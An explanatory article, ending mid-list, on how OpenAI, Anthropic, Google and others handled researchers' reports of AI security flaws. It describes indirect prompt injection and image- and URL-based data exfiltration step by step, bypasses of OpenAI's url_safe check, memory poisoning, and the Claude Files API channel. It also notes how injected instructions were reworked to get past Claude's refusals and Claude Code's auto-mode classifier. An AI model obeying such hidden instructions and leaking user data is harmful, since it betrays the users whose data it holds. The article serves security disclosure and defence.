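# When AI Vendors Decline to Fix Reported Security Flaws, and How Researchers Respond

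## How is a flaw in an AI product supposed to be reported and disclosed?

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice by which people who find security flaws in a product report them to its maker and eventually tell the public. Many software companies invite these reports by publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out the rules for receiving them. Some also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. Makers of AI assistants now receive such reports too, including reports that an outsider can trick an assistant into revealing its user's private data. Sometimes the company fixes the flaw, and sometimes it replies that the behaviour is a feature, a safety matter rather than a security one, or outside the scope of its programme. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, has reported such flaws to OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and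 Google since 2023 and published the outcomes.

### A typical flaw: the image that leaks

The disputes mostly begin with indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system reads content such as a web page or document and follows instructions hidden in it as if its user had given them. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of the web page as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words). The security researcher Ariel Fogel told a conference in June 2026 that nothing reliably enforces a boundary between them (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, points out that developers have precise guidance for preventing SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command, but none for preventing prompt injection.

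To steal data, the attacker also needs a way to get it out, known as data exfiltration, and an image is enough. Suppose someone is planning a surprise party with an AI assistant and has told it the venue, a restaurant named the Blue Lantern.

1. The user asks the assistant to summarise a web page about party games. The page's owner has hidden a line in it, addressed to AI systems, which tells them to end their summary with an image and to put the venue into the image's address.
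2. The model follows the line. It writes the summary and then an image link in Markdown, the simple notation that chat apps use for formatting. The link points to a server that the attacker runs, and its address ends in the words "blue-lantern".
3. The chat app on the user's screen turns the Markdown into a formatted page. When it comes to the image link it requests the file from that address, as a web browser would for any image.
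4. The request contains the whole address, so the name of the restaurant arrives in the attacker's server log.

The user hasn't clicked anything, and sees nothing odd if the image is a single transparent pixel. The trick works because a web address can contain data as well as a destination, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, and websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request.

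Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found this leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes an attack that uses the clipboard. A hostile website adds instructions to any text a visitor copies, and the visitor then pastes both into ChatGPT. The instructions could also make the chatbot attach a leaking image to all its later answers. Samoilenko reports that the instructions sometimes failed because ChatGPT's output varies from one run to the next, and that a user's earlier messages or code leaked easily but passwords and access keys were very hard to extract. Samoilenko says the attack exploits no vulnerability and only combines a set of tricks, but still urges OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from replying with Markdown images at all.

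The programmer Simon Willison (2023), who had coined the term "prompt injection", linked to the write-up under the same title on 14 April. He later added that OpenAI began to mitigate the problem in December. Rehberger found the leak independently a few days after Samoilenko. Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins* describes the form of prompt injection in the party example, where the hostile text is in a page that the assistant fetches itself.

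The leak is possible because the model follows instructions in the page and the app loads images from any server. Nobody knows how to reliably prevent the first weakness, but the second is an ordinary web security problem with standard fixes. Microsoft addressed the same leak in Bing Chat in May 2023 by sending a Content-Security-Policy header, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. This header tells the browser which servers it may load content from. GitHub disabled images from untrusted domains in its coding assistant, as Willison recounts in *GitHub Copilot Chat*. After such a fix, a hostile page can still manipulate the model, but the name of the restaurant no longer leaks through an image. OpenAI has since built a check called Safe Url for cases where the model has been manipulated. It looks for information from the conversation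 in an outgoing request. If it finds any, it either blocks the request or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation.

The repair does not stop every leak, because clickable links, automatic link previews and tools that send email can also carry data out. Each version of an app also needs the protection separately. Rehberger found that ChatGPT's phone apps, and later its macOS app, lacked the check that OpenAI had added to the website. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the firm Permiso Security had found ChatGPT's website still automatically fetching images from pages it had just summarised, which Permiso presented as a phishing risk. Even so, the flaw is well understood. It is also common, and Rehberger lists eleven products with the image leak, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat.

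### From report to fix

Suppose a researcher discovers the party leak and reports it, with steps to reproduce it. Reviewers first triage the report, deciding whether it is valid, how serious it is and who sees it. Many companies hire a platform to run this process. On HackerOne, one of the largest, a report starts as "new", according to the platform's *Report States*. It becomes "triaged" once someone has validated it and passed it on for repair, goes through "retesting" when there is a fix to check, and closes as "resolved".

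Google runs its own programme, which receives around 200 reports a week. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, triage takes up to a few days and the investigation that follows takes up to two weeks. If an engineer then files a bug with the product team, a panel usually decides on a reward within another two or three weeks. The priority given at triage only sets a report's place in the queue, and a report that first looks severe may turn out to describe a feature working as intended.

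Whether a researcher receives credit or money depends partly on how the company responds to the report. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* (July 2026 version) offers public recognition to the first person to report a flaw, provided that the company confirms it as a valid security issue and the researcher has followed the rules. Under the *Standard Disclosure Terms* of the rival platform Bugcrowd, a researcher qualifies for a reward by being the first to report a previously unknown issue that triggers a code or configuration change, so a company that decides not to change anything does not have to pay.

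Reports that do not lead to a fix close under one of a handful of labels, which concede very different things.

- *Won't fix* is a decision to close a report without changing the product. It leaves open whether anything is wrong. Google uses it when the product is working as intended, when the impact is so small that Google accepts the risk, and also when its own staff found the problem first and are already working on it. At Salesforce, "will not fix" means that the researcher reported the flaw in error.
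- *Not applicable* usually concedes least. On HackerOne it means that the report contains no valid, reproducible issue and demonstrates no security implications. The platform Intigriti, in *Submission states & close reasons*, extends it to behaviour that does not count as a security vulnerability in the context of the product, so the behaviour itself may be perfectly real.
- *Informative* concedes that the information is valid and denies that it calls for action. HackerOne notes that companies often use it to imply an accepted risk. Intigriti has a separate label for accepted risk, which does acknowledge a vulnerability, and keeps "informative" for reports that describe no distinct, exploitable one.
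- *Out of scope* refers to the programme's scope, the products and kinds of flaw that it accepts reports about. The label settles whether the report belongs in the programme. It leaves untouched whether the flaw is real or does harm.
- *Duplicate* means that the company already had the issue on record. It promises no repair. In Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* a duplicate inherits the state of the original report, which may itself have closed without a fix.
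- *Known issue* concedes that the problem exists and denies the researcher the discovery. It seldom has a status of its own: HackerOne's customers file known issues as informative or duplicate, and Google files those its staff found first under "won't fix".

The wording matters to companies as well. Bugcrowd used to close reports as "won't fix" when they were technically true but already mitigated, irrelevant in context or an accepted risk. It replaced the phrase with "informational" because, for legal or compliance purposes, "won't fix" could imply that the customer had chosen to leave something broken. But Bugcrowd's guide for researchers lists "informational" reports among rejected submissions, while calling them valid, and its guide for customers lists them among accepted ones. Anyone who wants to know what a vendor thinks of a flaw therefore has to read the explanation that came with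 the label.

Researchers also have a stake in how their reports are classified, because platforms base reputation scores on it. On HackerOne, a resolved report adds seven points to a researcher's reputation, an informative one changes nothing, and a not-applicable one subtracts five. This gives reviewers a reason to choose a milder label, and Intigriti warns companies against using "informative" as a "kind rejection" for reports that belong in a harsher category.

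### Who may publish, and when

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. People often call this responsible disclosure, but CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between researchers and vendors, considers that term too vague in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* Full disclosure means publishing the details whether or not a fix exists, typically with code that demonstrates the attack. Under non-disclosure, the details stay private, sometimes because a contract requires it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* also describes limited disclosure, in which the researcher tells users enough to protect themselves but withholds technical details that would help an attacker.

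The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Its *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. For example, a flaw patched on day 47 becomes public on day 77. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes on day 90. A vendor that can release a patch within another 14 days may ask for a grace period, which moves publication to day 120. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

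Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced the vendor, product and deadline for each report within about a week of making it, without giving technical details. This began as a trial (Willis, 2025), and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page was still listing new 90-day deadlines in November 2026.

Before Project Zero adopted deadlines, its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date. Google Project Zero (2019) uses the word "coordinated" only for that arrangement. Under it, many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025 the team had set its 90-day deadline on 2,131 vulnerabilities and published 95 of them without a patch.

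CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls for making a flaw public 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are exploiting the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an established standard. It credits the reporter by default and publishes the vendor's statement, even if the vendor disputes CERT/CC's assessment.

ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard for vendors, does not set a number of days for disclosure. According to its introduction, no single process could fit every case. The 2018 text lists a disclosure timeline as an optional part of a vendor's policy, and the only specific element listed as required is a preferred contact method. ISO (2018) confirmed this edition in 2024 and now marks it for revision. The standard applies to vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure". The draft scope in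 the *Cybersecurity* project entry from DIN, the German standards body, extends this to anyone who practises it.

All of this applies only if the vendor agrees there is something to fix. Suppose the company in the party example replies that its app is meant to display images. ISO defines a vulnerability as behaviour that violates an "implicit or explicit security policy", while HackerOne requires a violation of an "expressed" one. The vendor writes that policy, so if it says that loading an image violates nothing, the researcher has found no vulnerability under HackerOne's definition and has no fix to wait for before publishing.

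A few organizations have planned for a vendor's refusal to fix a flaw. When a vendor says it will not issue a patch, Google Project Zero makes the report public, marks it "WontFix", adds its own assessment of the vendor's response, and then treats it as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss. It says such disagreements are rare in its experience. The security firm VulnCheck normally gives vendors 120 days, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows the timeline to lapse if the vendor does not intend to remediate the flaw or issue an advisory.

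On bounty platforms, a vendor's refusal to fix a flaw can make it harder for the researcher to publish. Under HackerOne's default setting, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days if neither side objects, but a report closed in any other state needs both sides' agreement, and a programme may prohibit disclosure. Where the programme allows it, a researcher may publish as a last resort if a formal request to disclose has gone unanswered for 180 days despite regular reminders. Bugcrowd applies its disclosure rules even to reports it rejects as out of scope or not applicable, and it prohibits disclosure by default where a programme has stated no policy. It advises researchers who want to keep the right to publish an out-of-scope flaw to report it directly to the product's owner.

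## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic closed Johann Rehberger's reports?

Rehberger spent many years at Microsoft, according to SC Media's *‘ASCII Smuggling’ attack exposes sensitive Microsoft Copilot data*. Willison (2026) calls him "one of the most credible prompt injection researchers active today". In the four cases below, two at OpenAI and two at Anthropic, the company first told him there was no security flaw for it to fix.

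### ChatGPT's leaking images

Rehberger reported the image leak to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, because it affected Bing Chat, and to OpenAI the next day. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and started working on a fix. OpenAI had no bug bounty yet, so he corresponded with the company by email. He pointed out that plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT fetch web pages and use other services, would allow an outsider to trigger the leak remotely. OpenAI replied that displaying such images was a feature and that it planned no changes, as he recounts in *ChatGPT Plugins*.

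He then published the attack with a video demonstration. In September he sent OpenAI a draft of a follow-up. Because a web address holds little text, the new attack had a plugin turn the whole conversation into a document or video, and leaked only the link to it. He received only an automated response. Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* includes the full text of the hidden instructions and records the April report as "triaged as won't fix".

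By then Microsoft had fixed Bing Chat with a new header that allowed images from only a few trusted addresses, all belonging to Bing. Rehberger's later account dates the fix to May 2023, but the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* gives 15 June, the day Microsoft notified him. Even by the later date, the fix took less than ten weeks. Anthropic also closed the leak in Claude that year, while ChatGPT remained vulnerable, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. OpenAI therefore had a working fix to copy, although a strict version would have stopped ChatGPT from showing most images from the web.

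OpenAI made its first change in December 2023. Rehberger had just demonstrated live how a customised version of ChatGPT could steal a consenting victim's conversation. The next morning, he found that the web app had begun sending each image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe and loading the image only if the address passed the check. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes his first tests of this check. He made 36 image addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them passed. He could see no reason why the address for "a" passed and the one for "d" failed. With the nine that passed, he could still send out the word "hi", one letter per request.

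That was slow and easier to notice than the original attack, and Rehberger welcomed the change. But he complained that nobody outside OpenAI could tell how url_safe made its decisions, whereas anyone can read Microsoft's header in a browser. He also warned that OpenAI's other apps would need the check.

In October 2024 he reported several ways around url_safe, and he presented bypasses at Black Hat Europe that year. The simplest used a Microsoft cloud storage domain. url_safe treated the whole domain as safe, but anyone can open a storage account there and read its log of incoming requests. This bypass still worked in the summer of 2025. By then an attacker could steal more, because ChatGPT gave the model details of the user's recent conversations at the start of each chat.

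Rehberger asked OpenAI about a fix several times over a month and got no update. He published his findings in August 2025, at the start of his disclosure series, the Month of AI Bugs. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* names the domain but leaves out the exact hidden instructions, which he promised to release once OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

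OpenAI strengthened the check at about that time, and the change stopped the attacks he had shown. It explained the new design in January 2026, in a paper called *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents* and a shorter post. A list of trusted sites is not enough, OpenAI argues, because a trusted site can redirect a visitor to an untrusted one, and because strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. The storage accounts had exposed another weakness of such lists, which is that a trusted domain may rent space to an attacker. The newer check therefore examines the exact address:

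1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the public addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it. An address that was already public, independently of the conversation, is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.
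4. If the address is missing, ChatGPT either tries a different website or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

In the party example, the address ending in "blue-lantern" would fail at step 2. ChatGPT had just composed it, so the crawler could not have seen it.

An attacker can still leak information through the choice of address. Suppose the attacker's blog has 36 ordinary pages, all in the crawler's records, and the hidden instructions assign each one a letter or digit. ChatGPT then spells out the venue by loading the matching pages in order, which reveals the private information even though none of the addresses contains it. In principle, one request to any of *N* such pages can convey log₂ *N* bits, which is about 5 bits for 36 pages and 12 bits for 4,096. Rehberger suggests that an attacker could use thousands of addresses to build a larger vocabulary.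 To learn which of eight restaurants the user has booked, an attacker needs only one request.

Spelling things out this way is unreliable, because requests may arrive out of order and a browser may not request a file again if it has just stored it. "Blue Lantern" has eleven letters but only eight different ones, so the second L, E and N could be lost. Rehberger suggests that OpenAI deliberately prevent ChatGPT from visiting the same address twice in a session, though he had not tested whether OpenAI already does this. He also worries that some OpenAI developers won't know about the check and will release features without it. Still, Embrace The Red calls the new design "a significant improvement". OpenAI introduced it more than two years after saying it planned no changes.

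### False memories in ChatGPT

The gap in url_safe's coverage mattered in the second case. ChatGPT's memory feature stores facts about a user and supplies them to the model in later conversations. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could use prompt injection to plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. He wrote publicly about the danger of misinformation and scams, but withheld the more serious risk that a planted memory could also be an instruction to steal data.

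In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration of the complete attack. Someone using ChatGPT's macOS app opens a hostile page once, and the page plants a memory telling ChatGPT to add an invisible image to all its answers. From then on, these images send the attacker everything the user types and everything ChatGPT replies, even in new, unrelated chats. The images loaded because OpenAI had released the macOS app without the url_safe check, about six months after he had warned about exactly that.

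OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247 of the app. Rehberger waited for the fix before presenting the attack at the BSides Vancouver Island conference on 20 September, as is usual in coordinated disclosure. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* also shows the hidden instructions.

But OpenAI had repaired only the older flaw. It had accepted since December 2023 that it needed a defence against images that leak data, and it now extended that defence to another app. Web pages could still plant memories, which was the behaviour in the report OpenAI had closed in May, and Rehberger advised users to check regularly for memories they didn't recognise. Anthropic has since described this kind of persistence as a security problem, warning in *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, that an injection that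 reaches an agent's stored memory loads again each time the agent starts.

### Claude's Files API

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude's code-running feature internet access. The code runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what it can reach. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed connections to a short list of sites that supply software components, but the first entry on the list was Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to access Claude.

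Rehberger realised that an attacker could use their own Anthropic account to receive stolen data. Anthropic's Files API accepts uploads of up to 30 megabytes each. A hostile document could make Claude save the user's latest conversation as a file and upload it with the attacker's access key, so that the file appeared in the attacker's account. Claude often refused the document's hidden instructions, and Rehberger had to rework them before the attack was reliable.

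He reported this through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the ticket an hour later, with a reply calling the issue "explicitly out of scope" and explaining that it concerned model safety. He published *Claude Pirate* on Embrace The Red within days, again without the exact instructions. On 30 October he added an update saying Anthropic had confirmed that data exfiltration flaws like this one were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake, which he attributed to a "process hiccup".

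This corrected the classification, but the update didn't mention a fix. Anthropic's documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to outsiders, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Rehberger thought people would reasonably assume the default setting was safe. He recommended that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

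The leak reappeared in January 2026 in Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work that Anthropic had released two days earlier. The security firm PromptArmor connected Cowork to a folder of property records and gave it a document containing hidden text. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate, including parts of Social Security numbers, to an attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, but the same channel also worked in another test with Opus 4.5, which resists injection better.

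PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison (2026) linked to on 14 January, says that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but not fixed it. PromptArmor says it published because Anthropic was relying on users to protect themselves. Anthropic told users to watch for "suspicious actions" and keep sensitive files away from Cowork, while encouraging them to use it to organise their desktops.

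Anthropic has since closed this channel in Cowork. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic planned to change how Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer in which its code runs, interacts with the API. Anthropic described the completed fix in its May article, which Willison (2026) connected to the January leak. A filter inside the virtual machine now blocks API requests that don't carry the machine's own session token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The effect is close to what Rehberger had recommended seven months earlier.

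Anthropic credits "a third-party disclosure" without naming anyone. It says its custom network filter was the component that failed in "our most consequential incident", a leak it had ruled out of scope within an hour when Rehberger first reported it. Anthropic describes the repair only for Cowork, so it is unclear whether it added the same protection to the Claude chat service, where he had found the leak.

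Anthropic's explanation of its mistake also fits the bypass Rehberger found in ChatGPT. Anthropic had assumed that every domain on its permitted list was a safe destination, but permitting a domain permits everything anyone can do there, including uploading files to a stranger's account. OpenAI had made the same assumption about Microsoft's cloud storage. Both companies ended up checking something narrower than the domain: the exact address in ChatGPT, and the session token in Cowork.

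### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands on the user's computer. In auto mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions so the user does not have to approve each one. Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default on most paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests.

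Later that month Rehberger published an attack, with a video, against Claude Code. When Claude Code summarised a web page, content from the page led it to run an attacker's code on the user's computer. He tried three versions of the attack five times each, and each version succeeded three or four times. He considered the results representative of a motivated attacker but "not comprehensive". In a few runs Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

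Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The rest of the reply is known only through his paraphrase, which describes auto mode as a convenience feature that relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic had not commented publicly on the finding by 1 September. In late October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps.

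Anthropic's position here is more consistent than its handling of the Files API report. It had already said in its May article that any check of this kind will miss some attacks, and that auto mode catches roughly 83% of actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Rehberger agrees that the real protection comes from running the agent in a sandbox with restricted network access. They disagree about whether a company can disclaim a protection that it has switched on for most of its customers and compared favourably with human review.

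Anthropic does accept some reports of hostile code running through Claude Code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026 it received three reports of code that could run before the user had agreed to anything, for example when a developer had opened a downloaded project but had not yet said whether they trusted it, and it fixed all three flaws. In Rehberger's attack, the user had already handed such decisions to auto mode. The attack is also not a clear example of prompt injection. After a reader objected, Willison added on 30 August that Claude had not followed any malicious instructions from the website, and that the attack worked by misleading the agent about its surroundings.

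### What came before each change

Two of the reversals followed publication. Anthropic declared the Files API report in scope only after Rehberger wrote about it, and fixed Cowork after PromptArmor published its demonstration. OpenAI's first check for the image leak also appeared after months of public demonstrations. But Rehberger had noticed before his August 2025 post that url_safe was no longer visible in the app, so OpenAI was already changing it when he published.

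In the memory case, however, OpenAI fixed a leak before Rehberger showed the attack in public. It had dismissed a report about false memories, then received private proof that such memories could keep the leak running indefinitely. The stronger demonstration may have persuaded OpenAI, but the fix may also have added an existing check to an app that lacked one, which OpenAI had reason to do anyway.

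Neither sequence proves what caused the change. Anthropic might have caught its triage error on its own within five days, and it had a commercial reason to secure Cowork regardless of publicity. Publication did not change Anthropic's stated position on auto mode, and Microsoft began repairing Bing Chat in response to a private report.

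## Why do AI vendors rule such reports out of scope?

Other AI vendors besides OpenAI and Anthropic also turn away reports about how their models behave. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and appeared at USENIX Security, an academic conference, in 2026. The researchers took the vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, searched websites and bounty platforms for each vendor's policy, and compared archived versions with current ones.

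The researchers found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36%), not even an email address. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks. They counted 205 AI-related policy changes from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty, to August 2025.

Whether a policy accepts a flaw depends heavily on how the policy describes it. Prompt injection is in scope in ten policies and out of scope in four. Jailbreaking, in which users prompt a model to break its safety rules, is in scope in three and out of scope in eight. But nine policies accept flaws that give someone improper access to data, and none excludes them. The leak in the party example is a prompt injection that also gives an outsider access to private data, so whether it is accepted may depend on which of the two a reviewer notices first.

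The most common reason vendors give for excluding a flaw is that it has no demonstrable impact, which eight of them cite. Seven say the model is behaving as expected, five say the result is not reproducible, four say the risk is low, and two say they cannot patch it. Another group of eight, including OpenAI, sends AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.

These counts come from small numbers of policies and measure what vendors have written rather than how they handle reports. Vendors can be more or less receptive to reports than their policies suggest. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does not mention AI flaws in its policy, but it has patched one that let a prompt injection run code. The study lists Anthropic among nine "active supporters" of AI reports, but Anthropic at first closed Rehberger's Files API report as out of scope.

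### Expected behaviour and flaws without a fix

Some reported risks come from features that a product needs. An assistant that reads web pages has to take in text written by strangers, and a chat app that shows images has to fetch them. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a version from March 2025, distinguish security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". OpenAI's policy, which Piao and colleagues quote, stated that problems in a model "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Bounties pay for defects that engineers can repair, and engineers cannot yet prevent a model from sometimes following instructions in the text it reads.

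Joseph Thacker, who hunts bugs for bounties, accepts most of this but not the conclusion. Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that injection is usually just the means of attack, and that the bug to report is whatever the application then lets the model do. Take an assistant that reads the user's email. A stranger sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant leaks a summary of the inbox by loading an image from the stranger's server, by sending an email, or by fetching a web address. The injection is much the same each time, but the repairs differ:

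- For the image, the app can refuse to load files from unknown servers.
- For the email, it can ask the user before sending anything.
- For the web address, it can fetch only addresses that the user has supplied.

Thacker estimates from experience that this describes about 95% of cases. The exceptions are systems whose job is to make a judgement. For example, if an AI reviews security logs and raises alarms, an attacker can write text into the logs that makes it ignore a break-in. Restricting the AI's tools would not help, and having a human check everything would defeat its purpose. Thacker would call injection itself the vulnerability here, but advises developers to do what they can and accept the remaining risk.

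The history of the image leak supports Thacker's position, since Microsoft soon restricted the images that OpenAI had called a feature. Google's rules do not justify leaving a feature unprotected either, because they also call for safeguards against large-scale exploitation of such features.

Vendors have a better case when a fix would make the product worse. An agent that asks for approval before every web request is tiresome to use, and one that can't make requests at all is much less useful. GitHub's policy openly accepts some low risks as a "security/usability trade-off". That can be a good reason to leave a flaw unfixed, but researchers can dispute how a vendor weighs the trade-off, and a vendor that only calls the behaviour "expected" has not explained its judgement.

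### Safety or security

Security teams mostly deal with attackers who gain data or control they should not have. AI safety teams also deal with what a model produces, such as hate speech or dangerous advice. Companies have practical reasons to separate the two. An offensive answer may have no single line of code to fix. Intigriti's *Beyond CVSS* also argues that the standard scoring system for security flaws suits many AI security findings, but that safety findings need scores based on outcomes and tailored to the customer.

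A leak through indirect prompt injection is a security problem because an outsider obtains the user's data, and Microsoft classifies it as one. In a June 2026 copy of its severity table, Microsoft rates an injection that steals another user's data as "Critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything and "Important" if the victim has to act, for example by clicking something. The table cites Rehberger's work from 2023. Microsoft lists content problems such as hate speech separately, without severity ratings.

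OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless gave safety as the reason for closing Rehberger's reports on false memories and the Files API. The confusion is understandable, because injections and jailbreaks both use text to make a model do something its developer did not want. But someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is manipulating their own session, whereas an injection lets an attacker harm the user, as the page's owner does in the party example.

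On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The first risk it lists is third-party injection that makes an agent leak the user's sensitive information or do something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may move reports between this programme and its security bounty. A researcher who is told that a leak is "a safety issue" can therefore still qualify for a reward, at least if the leak affects an agent. The wording mentions the browser and ChatGPT Agent but not ordinary chats.

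### Proof of harm

Some reports show only that users can make a chatbot give them strange replies. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. It also excludes attempts to extract the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, one of which exposed the system prompt. According to TecnetOne, a security company, Microsoft replied that none of them qualified as a vulnerability. For the system prompt, at least, Microsoft was applying a published rule, which is easy to defend when the prompt contains no secrets.

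Researchers can answer this objection by demonstrating an attack that steals someone else's data, though that may not be enough. In December 2024 Willison wrote about Rehberger's reports on xAI's chatbot, Grok. The reports included ways to leak information, and Rehberger answered xAI's questions about severity and impact for several weeks before xAI closed them all as "Informational".

Reproducibility is harder to judge because injections work only some of the time. OpenAI's safety bounty requires an injection to succeed at least 50% of the time. This threshold gives reviewers a clear test and spares them from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works one time in ten would fail the test, but if 1,000 people encountered it, about 100 would lose data.

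### Google's list of known issues

In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, based on code it had licensed from an existing editor, Windsurf. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf that May and wondered whether Antigravity had inherited them. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* (Rehberger, 2025) describes five problems in the new editor. Two let an attacker use a hostile file to steal a developer's passwords and access keys, one through a tool that fetches web pages and the other through the familiar image leak.

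Soon after researchers began sending in reports, Google published a list of known issues in Antigravity. These included data exfiltration and execution of an attacker's code, both through injections that reached the agent's browser. Willison explains that Google paid no bounties for known issues, though it was working to fix them. Another researcher who reported the image leak said Google had flagged it as intended behaviour.

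Google (2023) had already applied this rule, excluding issues it knew about from its rewards for AI flaws. Vendors pay bounties for information, and the twentieth report of the same leak adds little to the first. Listing known issues publicly, rather than closing the reports quietly, also warns users and saves researchers from wasted work.

But Google published this list after it had released the product and outsiders had started to report the flaws. Windsurf had known about some of them for six months. Rehberger guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team "a bit off guard", and thought most of the flaws were relatively simple to fix. Listing a flaw also ends payment for further reports of it without setting a deadline for the fix. 0DIN, which publishes research on AI security, later described another attack in which Antigravity leaked an access key through an image. A copy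 of that report dates from June 2026.

Vendors can also count a bug as "known" because they already know about that type of bug. Thacker complains that some programme managers treat any two reports with "prompt injection" in the title as duplicates, even when they describe different bugs with different fixes. He recommends more specific titles, such as "Data Exfiltration via Dynamic Image Rendering". Under its written terms, Microsoft's Copilot bounty normally pays nothing for "vulnerability patterns or categories" for which Microsoft is investigating broad mitigations.

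### Where a security boundary begins

A security boundary is a barrier that a vendor promises to maintain, such as the one between two customers' accounts. If an attacker gets past it, the vendor has a flaw to fix. Vendors also build features that reduce risk without promising to stop every attack. Anthropic described Claude Code's auto mode to Rehberger as this kind of feature. Vendors have to distinguish the two, because otherwise every spam filter that missed a message would count as a vulnerability.

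The security firm Tenable found that attackers could use a file's name to inject prompts into GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that Microsoft did not consider this a security issue, because it believed Workspace Trust should deal with it. Workspace Trust asks users whether they trust a project before the editor enables all its features. By this reasoning, a user who trusts a hostile project has already given the attacker access.

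Mindgard, another security firm, rejects that reasoning for Google's Antigravity. Antigravity users must trust a project before they can use any core functions, so their agreement is very little evidence of what they meant to permit. In VS Code, Microsoft's editor, Mindgard notes that people can usually decline and still do most of their work. The reasoning is therefore a stronger defence for Microsoft than for Google, although a person can trust a colleague's project without realising that an AI might follow instructions in a file's name.

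Researchers also use the idea of a security boundary to argue against vendors. By default, Antigravity let the model decide whether a command was safe to run. The models often refused to download and run a program from a stranger, but Rehberger found ways around the refusals. He calls these refusals "suggestions, and not a security boundary", and concludes that the product needs a real one, such as requiring a person to approve each command.

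Google does accept reports about Antigravity when a user has switched such a control on. ndevtk (2026), in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)*, quotes the known-issues list, where Google invites reports of attacks that work with automatic execution turned off. *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in “Antigravity”* (April 2026) reports that Google also patched an injection that got around Antigravity's restrictive Strict Mode. The rule is consistent, but it gives the least protection to people who never change the default settings.

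### Mistakes and overload in triage

Sometimes the vendor has not made a decision at all. On 17 November 2025 PromptArmor reported a leak in the page where developers read the logs of apps they have built on OpenAI's models. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* demonstrates it with a mock tool that banks might use to check a customer's identity:

1. One of the web sources that the tool consults contains hidden instructions. They lead the model to write an image link with the customer's details in the address.
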